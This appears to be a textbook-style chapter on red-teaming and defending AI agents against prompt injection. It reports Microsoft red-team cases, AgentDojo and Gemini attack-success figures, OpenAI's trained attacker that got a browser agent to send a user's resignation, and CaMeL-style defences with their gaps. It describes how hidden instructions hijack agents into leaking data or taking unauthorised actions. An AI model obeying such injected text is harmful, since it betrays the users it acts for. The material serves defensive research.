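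### Faults outside the model

Microsoft's experience suggests that testers should examine the ordinary software in an AI product as carefully as the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues belong to the company's *red team*, which attacks Microsoft's products to find weaknesses. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

The team starts with the harm a product could do and works backwards, as in hazard analysis. The same language model can help write stories or summarise patient records, and an invented detail matters far more in a patient record. The testers also play users who mean no harm, such as a person in distress who turns to a chatbot.

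One operation examined a video-processing application that used generative AI and an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. An attacker could upload a specially prepared file and possibly reach internal resources through the server. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this flaw, and retraining the model would not have fixed it.

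Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe a weakness other researchers found in how GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot sent their answers. The answers were encrypted, but an eavesdropper could reconstruct much of the text from the lengths of its pieces. Only a more secure method of transmission could solve the problem.

These cases show that serious faults can lie outside the model, but not how common they are. The team chose its five case studies as illustrations, and in four of them the listed weakness was in the model. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes separate tests for the guardrails, for the software that manages the language model, and for the surrounding application, which would make faults easier to locate. Zhou also recommends repeating tests over time, because a supplier's update to the language model can change a product's behaviour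 even if the product's own code stays the same.

Several of Microsoft's operations combined weaknesses in the model with weaknesses in the software around it. In one, the testers used instructions hidden in outside content to make the model write a program, then ran the program to extract private data.

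## Assistants that read untrusted email and web pages

An assistant that summarises someone's email has to read messages from strangers. Its language model receives both the user's request and these messages as text, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from mere information. In a *prompt injection* attack, a stranger exploits this by putting instructions into an email, web page or other text that the assistant will read.

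If the model responds by adding an odd sentence to its summary, that is a component error and usually harmless. The system fails when the software around the model carries out an action the user didn't authorise, such as forwarding private messages to the stranger.

### How the deployment determines the test

To design a test, a developer has to know which inputs outsiders can write, which tools the agent has and what counts as harm. The answers differ between products, as these invented examples show:

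| Assistant | What outsiders can write | Tools | Failure to test for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Messages, attachments, invitations | Read and send email | Sends private data to a stranger |
| Banking assistant | Bills, payment descriptions | Transfer money | Pays the attacker |
| Network assistant | Fault reports, log entries | Change settings | Opens the network to outsiders |
| Hotel adviser | Hotel listings, reviews | Search only | Recommends a hotel because its listing told it to |

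The third row is based on *NetInjectBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that manage computer networks. Outsiders rarely write directly to such an agent, but their text can reach it through tickets and logs.

An agent with no way to send anything can't forward private messages, even if an attacker completely controls its model. Removing a tool can therefore make a dangerous error harmless. The hotel adviser, however, fails without taking any forbidden action, so a test that checks only for unauthorised tool calls would miss the failure.

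### Measuring attacks and completed tasks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides four simulated environments for such tests: an office with email and a calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The researchers paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gave 629 *security cases* from 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. A later version has more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

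Ordinary program code runs the tools and then checks whether the email was sent or the money was transferred. ToolEmu and Petri use language models both to stand in for the tools and to check the results, but an injected instruction could mislead those models too.

AgentDojo has three measures:

- *Task success* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- *Task success under attack* is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effects.
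- *Attack success* is the share of security cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

Suppose an agent has ten user tasks and there are five attacker goals, which makes 50 security cases. Without attacks, it completes eight of the ten tasks, so its task success is 80%. The security cases end as follows:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the user's task, with no harmful side effects | 30 | 60% |
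| Achieves the attacker's goal | 12 | 24% |
| Neither | 8 | 16% |

Task success under attack is 60%, and attack success is 24%. In the other eight cases, the attack fails, but the agent doesn't complete the user's task either. An agent that refused every request would have an attack success of zero, so attack success means little without the other two measures.

These are some of the results for models from 2024 or earlier, using one standard attack:

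| Model | Task success | Task success under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because a weak model that follows the attacker's instructions often fails to complete the task. Command R+ may look safe mainly because it fails at most tasks. But capability doesn't explain all of the difference between models. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus completed about the same share of tasks, yet the attack worked four times as often on GPT-4o.

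The success rate also varied widely by environment. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, probably because outsiders had written much of the text that the agent read there. Slack accounts for a sixth of the security cases but about a third of the successful attacks. A company whose assistant reads mostly internal documents would see a different success rate, so it should build its own test cases instead of relying on the average.

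Debenedetti and colleagues then added a program that scans tool results for injected instructions and stops the agent if it detects any. This cut attack success to about 8%, but the program raised so many false alarms that task success under attack fell from 50% to 21%. The 8% figure may also be too optimistic. *NetInjectBench* notes that *adaptive* attacks, which testers develop against a particular defence, have broken several published defences.

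### Training Gemini on successful attacks

Google DeepMind ran adaptive attacks on its Gemini models and used the results to train a new version. In the tests described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the user first reveals something private, such as a passport number, and later asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation that an attacker has written. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a tool that passes the private information to the attacker.

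The attacker doesn't know the passport number or the rest of the conversation, so the same text has to work on many users. For each setting, the researchers generated 2,000 artificial conversations. They used some to develop the attacks and others to measure how often the best one worked.

Three programs wrote the attacks and improved them according to Gemini's responses. Two of them, TAP and Actor-Critic, produced readable sentences, while Beam Search added random text. When Gemini 2.0 had no defences, at least one of the three succeeded in more than 70% of conversations in every setting. Developing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

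To repair the model, the researchers used *adversarial training*, which means training on attacks paired with the right responses. They collected thousands of successful attacks and generated new replies to them with a warning added to the model's input. They trained Gemini 2.5 on the replies that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked, and also used reinforcement learning. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar tests show whether the improvement carries over to a new tool.

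| Setting | Attack | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Random text almost stopped working, even with the new tool, but the best readable attack on the calendar still succeeded nearly every time. It took 2,160 queries to develop, half as many as against Gemini 2.0.

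Shi and colleagues had first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate dropped from 92% to 18%, but they note that they would have overestimated the model's robustness had they stopped there. The object detector that Dreossi and colleagues retrained showed the same pattern.

A simple addition to the system helped more than the training in the hardest case. The researchers placed a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. These are the success rates of adaptive TAP attacks in the calendar setting:

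| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want an assistant to give their passport number to an airline or a hotel. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning may work less well against longer attacks than in their simple tests, where the attacker needs only one extra tool call.

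The comparison between the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was also generally more capable. A version of Gemini 2.5 without this training would have been a better baseline. The claim that the training did no noticeable harm to the model's other abilities has the same problem. Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models in a public ranking, but it might have scored higher without the training. The researchers also tested the model without the additional safeguards in Google's products, so these rates don't apply to those products.

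### A trained attacker for a web browser

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has an agent that can view pages, click and type for the user. Any page it opens may contain a stranger's instructions, and the agent can do much of what the user can do in a browser, including sending email and money. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes how the company looked for attacks on this agent.

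OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it. The attacking model then receives a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning, and can revise and retest the injection several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so its attacking model has an advantage over real attackers.

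Many earlier automated tests looked for a single wrong tool call. OpenAI's attacker found ways to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies were ones that human testers had not found. In one example, the attacker placed an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

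OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model on the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's input and other safeguards. The account shows that the search found serious failures, but it includes no attack success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how many of the failures the update fixed.

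OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved". Fortune (2025) reported in December that Brave, a competing browser company, had warned in published research that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to such attacks.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

An attack success rate depends on how hard the attacker tried. AgentDojo's 47.7% success rate for attacks on GPT-4o comes from one standard wording. The rate rose to about 58% when Debenedetti and colleagues counted a case as a success if any of four wordings worked. The attackers who tested Gemini could use thousands of queries to improve their text, but then had to use the same text in every conversation.

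Repeated attempts can make a weak attack likely to succeed. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of at least one success. A company with millions of users should therefore also report how the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that attacks on its agent succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs (0.15%) in AgentDojo's banking environment. The original banking environment has only 144 security cases, so the runs probably include many repetitions of the same cases. The rate also can't be compared directly with the 94.6% for Gemini 2.5, which comes from different tasks and a search for the best attack on that model. The agent's low rate depends on its design, which limits what an injected instruction can do even if the model follows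 it.

### Separating the plan from the data

The best-known design of this kind is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", which Debenedetti and other researchers introduced in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program:

- The *privileged model* reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program. It never sees the untrusted text.
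- The *quarantined model* reads the untrusted text and extracts information from it. It can't call any tools.
- The *interpreter* runs the plan and calls the tools. It attaches a tag to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tool, the values and their tags against a security policy, then allows or refuses the call.

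Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's email address in a Slack channel and tell him about a meeting. The privileged model writes a plan like this one, adapted from an example by Nikolaou and colleagues:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

A stranger has posted a message in the channel telling the assistant to send out the company's files. The interpreter reads the channel and tags the messages as untrusted. The quarantined model may try to follow the stranger's instruction, but it has no tool for sending files. The plan uses the model's answer only as an address, so the attack can't add a fourth line to the plan.

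The stranger could still trick the quarantined model into returning a false address, which could send Bob's message to the wrong person. But the address came from untrusted messages, so the interpreter tags it as untrusted too. If the policy forbids sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources, the interpreter refuses the call.

However, it would also refuse without an attack, because Bob's real address would have the same tag. The policy checks only where the address came from, not whether it is correct. To complete the task safely, the assistant would need a trusted source for the address, such as the user's address book, or the user's approval.

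### The cost in completed tasks

Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of tasks it completes in AgentDojo's banking environment. They were presenting a competing design, so a measurement by a neutral group would be useful. A large drop is plausible because, as in the example with Bob, many ordinary tasks involve acting on information that somebody else wrote, such as the account number on a bill.

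CaMeL also checks each call only when the plan reaches it, so an agent may do a long investigation before the interpreter refuses the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole plan before it starts. Their program translates the plan into a set of possible runs and compares these with rules written in temporal logic, such as "the agent never cuts a computer off from the network unless the response team has approved it". If a run breaks a rule, the program returns that run as a counterexample so that the privileged model can write a better plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

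A fixed plan is harder to write for an agent that works from a screen, because what will appear there is not known in advance. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model write plans with many branches, for example one for a page with a cookie notice and one for a page without. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo tasks. The approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard set of computer tasks. The researchers left out CaMeL's policy checks, and adding them could lower this figure further.

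### Attacks that a fixed plan doesn't stop

An attacker who can't change the plan may still change the information in it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that sends today's schedule to the user's boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the whole message. The dishonest hotel listing is similar.

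Attackers can also exploit steps that a plan with branches already allows. In tests by Foerster and colleagues, an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice got the agent to click on it and open the attacker's website, and the click was part of the approved plan. A policy can easily state who may receive an email, but it is hard to write a rule for which clicks are safe because a click has no fixed meaning. The researchers tried checking the page's code and asking a second model, but their attacks exposed weaknesses in these checks too.

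Some tasks can't have a fixed plan. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email from a colleague, the steps are in the untrusted text. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limit of the design. AgentDyn, a newer set of tests described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes longer tasks in which outside text contains useful instructions. On such tasks, a defence that ignores every outside instruction would also ignore the ones the agent needs.

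The tags have to follow the data everywhere, which is hard to get right. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that using two models without tags can leak private notes, because the quarantined model can copy them into a reply that the plan then sends. Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's own tracking that could leak secret information. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), when one agent gives work to another, a value from an untrusted source can become part of the second agent's instructions, where its privileged model treats it as trusted. The paper solves this by passing such values separately and keeping their tags.

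### Permissions and user confirmation

Limiting an agent's tools is simpler than tracking its data. Debenedetti and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted text, and removed all the others. For instance, an agent that only had to summarise email could not send any. Attacks then succeeded 7.5% of the time, about as often as with the detection program, but the agent completed 56% of tasks under attack, compared with 21% with the detection program.

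Tool limits don't help if the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, which was true in 17% of the cases. For example, an agent that answers email must be able to send it. Tool limits also work badly when the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read the first results.

Developers can also restrict what the tools can access. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Atlas has a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts. In this mode the agent can compare prices but can't answer email.

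Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend building agents for narrower jobs. For example, if an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, a separate model can read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then cause that model to label it an invoice, but it can't make the agent send other files.

Atlas also asks the user to confirm certain important actions, such as making a purchase or sending an email. A careful user would probably have stopped the resignation letter. A false line in a long schedule is easier to miss, because the user expects both the recipient and the type of message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

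Tracking the data could make confirmation more useful by reducing the number of questions. The assistant could use CaMeL's tags to identify actions that depend on untrusted information, and ask the user to confirm only those. For the message about the meeting, the assistant could show the user Bob's supposed address, explain that it came from the Slack channel, and ask whether it is correct.
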